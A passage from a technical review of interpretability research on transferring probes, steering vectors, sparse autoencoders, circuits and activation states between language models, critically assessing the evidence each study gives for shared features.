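‖up(h_D) − h_R‖² + ‖down(h_R) − h_D‖² + α‖down(up(h_D)) − h_D‖² + α‖up(down(h_R)) − h_R‖²

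The first two terms penalise errors in mapping activations directly from each model to the other. The other two penalise errors after mapping activations to the other model and back, and their weight α is 1 in the experiments.

The researchers then stitched the models together and measured the next-token loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A lower loss is better. The percentages compare each stitched network with the intact model that produces the output.

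| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+5%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 2.81 (+1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

GPT-2 medium's late layers predict about as well from GPT-2 small's mapped state as GPT-2 small's own late layers do from the original state. They can use the smaller model's state, but they can't recover information missing from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits the result in all three pairs, but this doesn't fit Gemma or Pythia, where the stitched network does worse than either model alone. The stitched Gemma network gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model does,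 on a geometric average. So the map itself must lose information that the larger model's late layers use.

### Moving a whole autoencoder

An SAE trained on the donor encodes a state as a list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = σ(h_D W_e + b_e)

rebuilt state = f W_d + b_d

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero. To use this SAE on the recipient, a researcher can map the recipient's state down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. Substituting the two maps gives

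f = σ((h_R P_down + b_down)W_e + b_e) = σ(h_R(P_down W_e) + (b_down W_e + b_e))

rebuilt state = (f W_d + b_d)P_up + b_up = f(W_d P_up) + (b_d P_up + b_up)

The brackets on the right contain the weights of a new SAE that runs directly on the recipient. Its encoder directions, the columns of P_down W_e, follow the rule for probes from the previous section, and its decoder directions, the rows of W_d P_up, follow the rule for steering vectors.

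The new SAE works much better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the recipient. The share of unexplained variance rises from 11% on the donor to 39% on the recipient for GPT-2, from 17% to 52% for Pythia, and from 21% to 42% for Gemma.

A dictionary from a narrower model can't span a wider model's activation space, because the narrower model's width limits the rank of both maps. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so features transferred from small to medium leave at least 256 of medium's dimensions unspanned. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, because its extra directions would lie in the same 768-dimensional subspace.

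Chen and colleagues partly attribute the poor scores to this limit, but judging by their figures, it probably explains only a small part of them. Sending GPT-2 medium's state down to 768 dimensions and back raises its loss by only 0.04. With GPT-2 small's SAE in the middle of the same round trip, the loss rises by 0.96, although that SAE raises GPT-2 small's own loss by only 0.08. Most of the damage therefore happens when the donor's SAE reconstructs the recipient's states. The round-trip terms may contribute to this, because they reward a downward map for storing information about the larger model in any available direction, including those that the smaller model hardly uses and for which its SAE has no features.

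The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On the larger Pythia model, an SAE that started from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation needed to fit the maps, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not the computation needed to train the smaller model's SAE, which is about two thirds of that for the larger model's SAE. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the smaller model's SAE or needs it anyway.

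### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification datasets, moving them from the smaller Pythia model to the larger. A probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model, after the downward map, as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features did well on most datasets without retraining, but poorly on recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features largely closed the gap, which shows that the features still carried the information but needed different probe weights.

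How well transferred vectors steered the language of a response varied widely by language. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector between text in that language and English text, and mapped it between the Gemma models. They then counted how often the model answered English prompts in the target language. For German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, vectors mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model had 83% to 98% of the effect of the 2B model's own vectors. For nine other languages, including Czech, Finnish and Hungarian, they had 15% or less.

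Transfer in the opposite direction, from the 2B model to the 9B model, is harder to interpret because many of the 9B model's own vectors failed. Its French vector produced French 9% of the time, while the 2B model's did so 69% of the time. The paper's summary score caps such cases at 1, and it gives Latvian and Lithuanian a 0 although neither vector worked.

Transfer worked better for languages more common in the web text used to fit the maps. That text is overwhelmingly English, so the maps were fitted on very little Latvian. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that the two models represent the less common languages differently. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their weaker results on instruction-following. They left the chat format's special tokens out of the fitting data, but took the steering vectors from a position just after such tokens.

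To compare structural and semantic features, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and changing the content. Features active in the original and all five rewrites, such as one for nouns after "the", were classed as structural, and the rest, such as one for geometric concepts, as semantic. They then measured how closely each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction matched between the models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly.

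Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. But they also note that structural features are active more often and so account for more of the variance, which means a map fitted by squared error will reproduce those features more accurately whether or not the models share them better.

A few features in GPT-2 small have known functions, and the researchers tested whether the features kept those functions in GPT-2 medium. Two features that affect the model's confidence more than its choice of word kept their unusual geometry. Another feature switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token. The researchers found one head in GPT-2 medium where the transferred feature had the same effect and another where it had the opposite effect. The one match is weak evidence because there were a couple of hundred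 later heads to search.

### An autoencoder that fails on another training run

The limit on dimensions disappears when the two models have the same width and architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. McCann (2026) studied this case in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, using nine Pythia-70M models and a tiny transformer that checks brackets, and also described the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. McCann trained an SAE on one model, applied it unchanged to the others, and measured explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average state.

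On the Pythia models, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third of the six layers onward. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation from each model to the one with the SAE. After the rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked uniformly random, which makes sense if each model's random starting weights determine its coordinates.

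Even a single model's coordinates may change during training. In a test using an early checkpoint and the end of the same Pythia run, an SAE trained on one scored −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after a rotation. It is unclear from the write-ups which of the two the SAE was trained on. McCann considers this the least certain result because it comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

The failure without a rotation is expected from the earlier raw-copy experiments. Surprisingly, though, the decoder directions of separately trained SAEs seemed to match without any rotation. McCann trained an SAE on each model and paired each feature with the most similar decoder direction in another model's SAE. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders match while the encoders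 read from rotated coordinates.

This explanation doesn't work because a decoder has to rebuild states in its own model's coordinates. If a random rotation separates two models, their decoder directions should differ by the same rotation. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.16, far below 0.91.

The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and changed little during training. McCann doesn't say how they were initialised, but describes a sample of only about 65,000 tokens for training and evaluating the Pythia SAEs, compared with 4 billion tokens for a full run in Chen and colleagues' work. Comparing each trained direction with its starting value would settle the question. Until then, the high similarities are not good evidence that the models share features.

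The high scores after rotation are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the bracket model, random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated states from another model. The noise contains no features of the text, so an SAE can reconstruct a state well without detecting any.

A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. After the rotation, the average correlation in Pythia rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had correlations above 0.5. This supports the weak form of universality for these models, but it is much too weak to support McCann's claim that SAE features are universal up to a rotation.

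### Learning one dictionary for several models

A transferred dictionary contains only the donor's features, so it can't reveal one that exists only in the recipient. Researchers can instead train a single dictionary on both models at once. A crosscoder does this by computing one list of feature strengths from both models' activations on the same text, then rebuilding each model's activation with a separate decoder:

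f = σ(h_D E_D + h_R E_R + b)

rebuilt h_D = f W_D + c_D

rebuilt h_R = f W_R + c_R

A crosscoder gives each feature one direction in each model. If both directions are long, both models use the feature, and if one is close to zero, only the other model uses it. This makes crosscoders a standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. But they need activations from every model to compute how active each feature is, and they reconstruct activations poorly when only one model is running.

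In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed a joint dictionary that works with one model at a time. They trained it on base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The dictionary has 32,768 features, which they call latents, and each model has its own encoder and decoder. Because the models use different tokenizers, they matched short stretches of text and compared the models at the last token of each.

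Training allows 128 latents to be active at each such position. Half the time, the method scales the four models' scores so that no model dominates, adds them up for each latent, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Otherwise, it selects the latents using only the scores from one randomly chosen model, which prepares each encoder to work alone. The loss trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activation from that model's latents and from those of every other model.

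The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. When latents were selected separately for each model, the typical latent's strength had a correlation of 0.79 between models. The correlation was only 0.43 for separately trained SAEs, even after each latent was paired with its best match. But some of that difference comes from the SAEs rather than the models. Two SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained on the same Qwen3 model from different starting points had a correlation of 0.77, so matching separate dictionaries understates what the models share.

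The researchers also used the dictionary to patch across models, encoding one model's activations, decoding them with another model's decoder, and putting the result into the second model. On average, this recovered 94% of the gap in next-token loss between replacing the activation with its average and leaving it alone, compared with 95% to 97% using the second model's own latents. The loss figures understate how much the predictions changed, since the output diverged from the model's normal output roughly twice as much as it did with the model's own latents.

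This transfer works between model families and explains more of the recipient's variance than the best linear map in all 12 directions. However, encoding a state into 32,768 latents and keeping only the strongest is much more flexible than applying a linear map, so its success is weaker evidence of how similar the original activations were.

### Sharing that comes from the training

Training one dictionary on both models can create some of the sharing it appears to reveal. Suppose one vision model recognises cats by their ears and another by their fur, and every cat in the training images has both. Because the number of active latents is limited, training favours a single latent, with an "ears" direction in the first model and a "fur" direction in the second, over two separate ones. The dictionary would then contain a shared "cat" feature even though the models respond to different things.

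In an earlier, smaller version of their study, Ognev and colleagues removed the loss term that rewarded rebuilding one model from another's latents. Each model's own reconstruction barely changed, going from 94.5% to 94.3% of the performance of separate SAEs. But the typical correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained across models fell from 60% to 4%. The same activations can therefore produce two dictionaries that work about equally well for each model but differ greatly in how much the models seem to share. Training still encouraged the remaining correlation of 0.70, because the models had to use a common selection of latents.

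Adding a model after the dictionary is trained is a better test of shared features, because the new model can't influence what the latents represent. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for a fourth. When the latents were selected using the first three models, the fourth model's decoder explained about 95% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. When they were selected using the fourth model itself, the figure was about 98%. The first three models must therefore divide up the text in a way that also suits the fourth.

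The test could have succeeded even if the models had learned different features. Some latents may only record which word the model has just read, and almost any network's state contains that information. Repeating the test with an untrained network as the fourth model would show how much of the success depends on learning.

### What a shared latent does in each model

Two models can activate the same latent on the same text and still use it differently. To test this, Ognev and colleagues gave each latent an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the input text, and an output score, for how clearly changing it affects the model's output. Between pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A latent that strongly affects one model's output therefore tends to affect another's, but with many exceptions.

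The output score alone doesn't show that a latent has the same effect in different models, since it could promote sports words in one and legal words in another. A separate check found that the sets of words the same latent made more likely in different models overlapped far more than the sets for mismatched latents. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models are only partly aligned in how they use the latents.

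Steering gave similar results. Increasing a latent for a broader topic or concept pushed all four models towards that concept at comparable strengths, although the loss of fluency varied. Latents that detect a particular token never steered any of the models. This would make sense if such a latent records a word that has already appeared, since a word's appearance is not generally a reason to repeat it. Token detectors can therefore correlate very highly between models without showing that the models share anything that drives their output.

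The evidence for shared high-level concepts is also more limited than the size of the dictionary suggests. Automatic labelling gave clear descriptions in only about 11% of the cases tested, a rate similar to that of the separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues also searched for 13 families of concepts known from earlier work, such as positive and negative evaluation, and required each latent to respond in all four models. Most candidates failed, and the paper presents six that passed.

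### From features to circuits

Two models can share a feature but compute it from different earlier features. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) addresses this by transferring a description of a circuit, in the form of scores for how important each component is to a task. A learned matrix maps the donor's scores to predicted scores for the recipient's components. If the recipient's highest-scoring components can perform the task alone, the donor's circuit has helped to locate the recipient's without a full search. The two circuits could still work differently, because the scores only measure how much each component matters.

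Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compare the features inside the circuits in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They build on the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a network's MLP layers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it reads sparse features z from the residual stream at every layer, and each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and all later ones:

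MLP output at layer m ≈ sum over all layers l ≤ m of z_l W_(l→m)

Replacing the MLP layers with this approximation lets researchers trace how features in early layers affect later features and the final answer. Thasarathan and colleagues train one such system on two vision models together and call the result a Universal Circuit. For an image class such as "rabbit", they reduce each model's circuit to the features the model needs, then keep only the features found in both circuits.

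This intersection usually contains a few hundred features per pair of models and achieves 89% to 98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both. Hundreds of other shared features appear in only one model's circuit, so the models can represent the same concept but rely on it to different degrees. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that large vision models share algorithms that span many layers.

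The high accuracy alone doesn't establish this. Accuracy is measured against the full circuit in the trained replacement, so the replacement's own errors don't lower the score. Late features that only indicate "rabbit" could also account for much of the accuracy, even if the two models reached that answer differently. Removing the shared features from early layers only, or comparing the shared features with random sets of the same size, would help separate these possibilities.

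Joint training is a concern here too, perhaps more than in SharedSAE, because the method also trains the features to reproduce the models' outputs. At every step of a circuit, one shared feature could stand for ears in one model and fur in the other. To test for this, one could train a Universal Circuit on one trained and one untrained model and count the shared features it finds.

Thasarathan and colleagues also used a Universal Circuit to transfer a class from one model to the other without further training the recipient. This is more direct evidence, because the recipient has to produce the right answer using the donor's features. But if the images used to train the Universal Circuit included that class, the method had already learned how the two models' responses to it correspond. Leaving the class out of that training would test whether the correspondence extends to new classes.

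## Transferring the state of a single computation

Researchers usually compute a steering vector by averaging over many prompts, so it carries a general tendency, such as refusing requests or answering in German, but can't carry what a model has computed about one prompt. Suppose the donor's prompt contains "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the recipient, whose prompt lacks that sentence, has to output the country Alice is in. To output "Greece", the recipient needs Alice's location, which is available only from the donor in this run. The transferred state has to be right about this one input, and errors can't average out over other prompts.

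Most researchers who have tried this want AI agents to exchange information faster. A model has to write a text message token by token, and the text leaves out much of what the model's activations contain. The activations are available as soon as the model has read its prompt.

### Sending an activation instead of a message

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, take the donor's state a at the last token of its prompt. They run the recipient on its own prompt up to a chosen layer, combine its last-token state b with a, and let the recipient continue. They tried three ways of combining the states:

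sum: b ← a + b

mean: b ← (a + b) / 2

replace: b ← a

The question about Alice comes from one of their two test games. In the other, the donor reads a tip sheet about several companies and the recipient picks one to invest in. The researchers tried every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on these games and chose layer 26 for both models. The table gives accuracy when donor and recipient are two copies of the same Llama model.

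| Method | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip sheets, 3B | Tip sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0% | 2% | 38.6% | 54.3% |
| Text message | 69% | 77% | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Sum | 34% | 71% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| Mean | 36% | 70% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| Replace | 78% | 83% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| One model reads both prompts | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Replacement beat the text message every time and nearly matched a single model that had all the information. A single vector can therefore carry the relevant fact. But when both models are copies of one network, this is ordinary activation patching between two prompts, so it can't show whether different models encode the fact in the same way.

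Ramesh and Li used Llama-3.2-3B as the donor and Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient on seven benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Both models read the same question. They compared replacement with a two-round text debate, in which each model revises its answer after reading the other's. Replacement scored higher than the debate on five benchmarks, tied on one, and scored lower on the school maths problems of GSM8K (64% against 75%). The reported improvement of up to 27% is relative, and comes from formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. Across all 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, replacement averaged 62.7% and the debate 60.7%. Replacement needed less than a quarter of the debate's computation.

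These gains came from raw copies, made without aligning the two models' coordinates. The donor's state has 3,072 entries and the recipient's has 4,096, so the method kept the recipient's first 1,024 entries and overwrote the rest. Raw copies even raised some scores between model families, such as Qwen and Llama. Ramesh and Li suggest that changing one position disturbs the recipient very little, or that different models converge on the same representation. Gains were also larger for pairs of models with more similar activations. However, the similarity score ignores rotations, as CKA does, so it can't show that the recipient could use a raw copy.

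The patch may instead have changed how the recipient approached the questions. On college biology, the donor alone scored 11%, the recipient 50% and the patched recipient 78%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the donor's score probably reflects badly formatted answers as well as gaps in its knowledge. In several of the paper's examples, the patched model starts with "Step 1" and reasons through the question in steps, which often improves accuracy. Ramesh and Li don't report a shuffled control, in which the patched state comes from a different question, to show whether the content of the activation mattered.

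A linear map trained by direct matching on 3,072 sentences of web text raised the score on four benchmarks and lowered it on three. If the raw copies carried useful content in the wrong coordinates, one would expect the map to help more consistently, although 3,072 sentences are very few for a map with 12.6 million weights. Training the map on GSM8K's own practice problems instead raised accuracy on the test problems from 66% to 78%.

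### A close match that the recipient couldn't use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, ran many of the missing controls. The donor, Pythia-160M, and the recipient, Pythia-410M, share a tokenizer, so every token had an exact counterpart. Each of the 396 test prompts contained context and a question that required several steps of reasoning. Both models read the whole prompt. The researchers mapped the donor's states from layer 8 into the recipient's space at layer 16, about two thirds of the way through each model, and changed the recipient's state at every position.

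The researchers scaled each of the recipient's states to length 1 before fitting the linear map, so the map learned directions but not lengths. It did very well on the usual measures, with an average cosine of 0.97 between its outputs and the recipient's own states and 88% of their variance explained. But the mapped states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the recipient's real ones.

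The models never gave a correct answer without other text, so Zhang and Xin marked an output correct if it contained the answer as a whole word or phrase.

| What happened to the recipient's states | Outputs containing the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Nothing, but the recipient read a text message from the donor | 8.3% |
| Small addition of the mapped states | 9.3% |
| Blend, with a weight of 0.30 on the mapped states | 4.9% |
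| Replacement with the mapped states | 0.3% |
| Replacement, with lengths corrected | 0.8% |
| Replacement with mapped states from another prompt of the same length | 0.5% |
| Replacement with random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |
| Replacement with zeros | 0.3% |
| Replacement with the recipient's own states | 8.8% |

Putting the recipient's own states back changed nothing (last row), which shows that the patching code worked. The small addition made no reliable difference (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points), and replacing the states was almost as harmful as deleting them. Zhang and Xin conclude that a state can closely resemble the recipient's own and still be unusable.

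A high cosine similarity can hide the loss of information about the prompt. Suppose every state is the sum of a fixed vector of length 0.97 and an orthogonal vector of length 0.24 that depends on the prompt. A map that always returned the fixed vector would score a cosine of 0.97 but carry no information about the prompt. The explained variance suggests that the real map did better, but it may have captured mainly broad differences between tokens, such as the difference between the first token and the rest. Mapped states from the wrong prompt did about as badly as those from the right one, so there is no sign that the recipient could use anything specific to the question.

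However, a large overall error doesn't always prevent a transfer, as the rotations between the monolingual Goldfish models showed. Success depends on whether the error falls on directions that the recipient's later layers use for the task, and neither cosine similarity nor explained variance measures that.

The experiment was very unlikely to show a benefit, however. The recipient had already read the prompt, and the donor was a smaller model whose text messages didn't help either, so it may have had nothing useful to send. With a scale of 0.01, the added vector was also at most about 1% as long as the recipient's own state, and much shorter if the researchers didn't correct its length first. The recipient's 8.8% may also overstate its ability. Zhang and Xin checked 65 outputs that contained the answer under a looser rule. Only five actually answered the question, all from runs with a text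 message, and in another 29 the answer appeared by accident.

The harm from replacement is clearer than its cause. Zhang and Xin argue that the wrong length contributed only marginally, because correcting it barely helped. But the two conditions differ by only about two outputs out of 396, and both results are too close to zero to tell how much each kind of error contributed. Replacing every position amounts to stitching, which did far less damage when Chen and colleagues tried it on smaller Pythia models, using maps fitted to unnormalised activations. If Zhang and Xin corrected every state to one average length, the first token's state would still have been badly wrong, because its activations are massive. Their result covers one pair of models, one layer and one task, and they present it as a limited finding about this kind of map.

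### The right theme, but not the answer

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, gave the donor a simple question, such as how many wheels a bicycle has. The recipient's prompt was only "Answer:". A mapped state from the donor replaced the recipient's last-token state at a middle layer and was its only source of information about the question. The recipient then generated 25 tokens.

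The map was a small neural network, which Cárdenas Piepereit first tested without patching. For each of 20 new questions, the test checked whether the recipient's state closest to the mapped one belonged to the same question. It did 45% of the time from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 50% from Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B and 45% from Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture, the map did no better than chance, so Cárdenas Piepereit left that model out of the patching test.

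The patching test compared the recipient's text with the same 20 questions, again by finding the closest state. In the control condition, the recipient received a mapped state from a different question.

| Donor and recipient | Mapped state retrieves the question | Written text retrieves it | Written text, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
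| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair passed, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. Even this result is fragile, because the significance test treats the 30 trials as independent when they are three runs on each of ten questions. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions.

The successful outputs rarely contained the right answer. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and after the question about bicycle wheels it wrote about how many legs animals have. The mapped state seems to have carried the general subject and the kind of question, which is more like what a steering vector carries than like the result of a computation. This also fits the retrieval scores, because a mapped state only has to be closer to the right question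 than to 19 others, and the general subject may often be enough for that.

Cárdenas Piepereit lists possible reasons for the failures with Mistral, including its size, its lack of instruction tuning, the layer chosen and the reduced numerical precision of its weights. Precision alone is unlikely to explain why Mistral differed from Phi-3, whose weights had the same reduced precision. The mapped vector may also have been the wrong kind of state for that position. It represented a whole question, apparently as an average over the question's tokens, while the last token of "Answer:" normally holds a state that leads to the next word. Patching in Mistral's own state for the question would show whether any vector of this kind can work there. Without that comparison, the failures are weak evidence about whether Mistral and the donors share features.

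### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different amounts of the recipient's state. Zhang and Xin replaced the state at every position, so all of the recipient's information about the prompt had to pass through the map, and an error at any token could make the output worse. Ramesh and Li replaced the state at one position in a late layer. On the benchmarks, the recipient still had information about the question from all its other tokens, which limited the harm from the replacement but also makes the correct answers weaker evidence of transfer. When they added the donor's states at every position, scores were lower than with last-token replacement on all seven benchmarks. Cárdenas Piepereit also changed one position, but the recipient had no other source of information.

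Models fine-tuned from the same base don't need a map, but replacement between them can still fail. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, repeated Ramesh and Li's games with such models. In the countries game, where scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, replacement scored 0.00 for all three pairs in the main results. The recipients scored 0.01 to 0.08 with no communication and 0.51 to 0.57 when given both prompts. On the tip sheets, replacement helped two of the pairs and reduced the third pair's score to zero.

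Shi and colleagues argue that replacement deletes the recipient's last-token state, which matters more than any other in late layers. Ramesh and Li had assumed the loss would be harmless because the earlier tokens contain most of what the recipient needs. The same operation scored 83% in one study and zero in the other, and neither view explains why. Whether the models were identical or fine-tuned doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Shi and colleagues report similar trends for their other pairs, including some made up of two copies of one model.

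Their own method passes the donor's key-value cache to the recipient without replacing any of the recipient's states. The recipient's attention heads can then read the donor's tokens as if they were an earlier part of the prompt. With 70% of the layers, this method scored 0.57, 0.41 and 0.19 on the countries game. So the fine-tuned recipients could use the donor's information when it was added alongside their own states, even in pairs where replacing a state had failed completely. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the cache contains vectors for every donor token and many layers, while the replacement supplies a single vector.

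### Training the map for use

The maps in the experiments by Ramesh and Li, Zhang and Xin, and Cárdenas Piepereit all came from direct matching. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, used task-loss matching instead. They trained a neural network F, called a fuser, that reads both models' caches for the same question and adds a correction to the recipient's:

new cache = recipient's cache + F(recipient's cache, donor's cache)

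Both models stayed frozen while the fuser learned from the recipient's errors in predicting the next token. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the donor and Qwen3-0.6B as the recipient, accuracy averaged 48.0% over four multiple-choice benchmarks. The recipient averaged 37.0% alone and 42.6% when the donor sent it a text message.

Even with training for use, replacing the recipient's cache with the donor's averaged only 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. Adding the fuser's output to the recipient's cache raised the average to 44.9%, and letting the system switch off the correction in some layers raised it to 48.0%. This is the clearest evidence for adding over replacing, although the additive fuser also had the advantage of receiving the recipient's cache as input.

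Most of the improvement doesn't require a second model. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as its own donor, average accuracy still reached 46.4%, which accounts for 9.5 of the 11 points gained. The fuser has 478 million parameters, about 80% as many as the recipient, so it can learn much about answering such questions by itself. The donor seems to contribute something, since larger donors generally produced larger gains. But the high accuracy mostly shows that a trained fuser can improve the recipient, and is much weaker evidence that the recipient uses what the donor has computed.

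Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured this difference directly. They studied systems in which one agent passes internal states to another, and replaced some of these messages with ones that the sender had produced for a different question. The effect of a message on accuracy then splits into two parts:

total effect = (wrong question's message − no message) + (right question's message − wrong question's message)

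For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, messages raised accuracy by 15.0 points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only the other 6.7 depended on what the sender had worked out about the question. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from communication.

The same control can reveal a transfer that overall accuracy hides. On GSM8K, messages between the Qwen3-4B agents lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so having the right content raised accuracy by 5.2 points. The recipient was using the content, but the disturbance from receiving any message outweighed the benefit. With Qwen3-8B, both effects changed sign in a test of only 60 problems, so the balance between them can't be assumed to hold across models.

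Other studies of trained channels use versions of this test. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) replaces the message with one from another task, and also rotates messages at random to separate their content from their general statistics. For its multiple-choice questions, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also requires the substitute message to come from a question with a different answer label. Otherwise, a message pointing to option B would look useful on any question whose answer was B.

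## What a successful or failed transfer shows about shared features

A successful transfer supports universality only if several other things are true. Suppose the donor has read five objects and the recipient has read three. A researcher maps the donor's state into the recipient, which then gives five responses. The argument that both models have the same feature for number goes like this:

1. The patch changed the recipient's output in the way that a shared number feature predicts.
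2. The alignment map is too simple to have caused this change by itself.
3. The recipient used the inserted state in the way it uses its own.
4. Therefore, both models have the feature.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a shared feature has to affect the later layers of both models, and the patch tests only the recipient's. The donor could store the number without using it. To rule this out, the researcher also has to patch the number within the donor and check that the donor's answers change.

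How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the models did not share the feature:

new odds of sharing = old odds × (chance of the result if shared) / (chance of the result if not shared)

A strict test gives stronger evidence than an easy one when the transfer succeeds, but weaker evidence when it fails. In a hypothetical case, an easy test, such as a stitch with a task-trained map, succeeds 90% of the time when the models share the feature and 60% of the time when they don't. Success then multiplies the odds that they share it by 90/60, or 1.5, while failure multiplies those odds by 10/40, or 0.25. A hypothetical strict test succeeds 60% of the time when the models share the feature and 3% when they don't, so success multiplies the odds by 20 and failure by 40/97, or about 0.41.

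### Disturbances and finished answers

The predicted effect should be one that merely disturbing the receiving model is unlikely to cause, such as giving exactly five responses. Stopping an unwanted behaviour doesn't qualify, because a disturbance might well do that too. Patching in random vectors of the same length, as in the tests of Syed's transfers, shows how much effect a disturbance alone can have.

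Unlike random vectors, a mapped state from a different prompt tests whether the patch supplied something general, such as the topic or the format of the answer. The messages about the wrong problem in Zhang and Emu's experiment are an example.

A patch can also have the predicted effect because it copies an answer the donor has already computed, as may have happened in the box experiment with Llama and Goat. Giving the two models different prompts distinguishes this from the transfer of a shared intermediate feature. In the example of adding three digits, suppose the donor gets 4, 5, 6 and the recipient gets 1, 2, 3. The recipient should answer 12 (4 + 5 + 3) if the patch transfers the sum of the first two digits, and 15 if it transfers the donor's final answer.

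### What a simple map rules out

A simple map can still have many parameters. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space, for example, has about 8.4 million free parameters. It is restrictive only because it must preserve distances and angles, unlike the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

Two controls help with any kind of map. The first tests the map on concepts absent from the fitting data, where a map that had only memorised pairs would fail. The second repeats the transfer with an untrained model to see how much of the success depends on the model's training.

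The second control usually gives a partial result. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers of ten language models with random ones but kept their output layers, the similarity between the models' word directions was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the trained models. Much of the similarity therefore came from the output layers, which the residual stream connects directly to every earlier layer. In image classifiers, random layers cut the steering effect of a transferred direction from 6.39 logits to 1.81. The difference between the trained and untrained results is the evidence that the models learned something similar in their layers, and it is smaller than the trained result alone.

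### The right answer by the wrong route

The third premise is the hardest to check. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how a patch can produce the right answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit is always 0, but it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose a researcher patches in a state from a run on x′, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit alone. The state becomes

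h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. This is exactly what patching the third unit would give. The patch has picked up the change in the first unit and used it to activate the second.

An alignment map can do the same thing between two models. If this network is the recipient and the donor holds the number x′, a map trained for accuracy could insert (0, x′/2, 0). The recipient would then output x′, although it never produces such a state on its own. With direct matching, the target would be (x′, 0, x′), the recipient's own state for x′.

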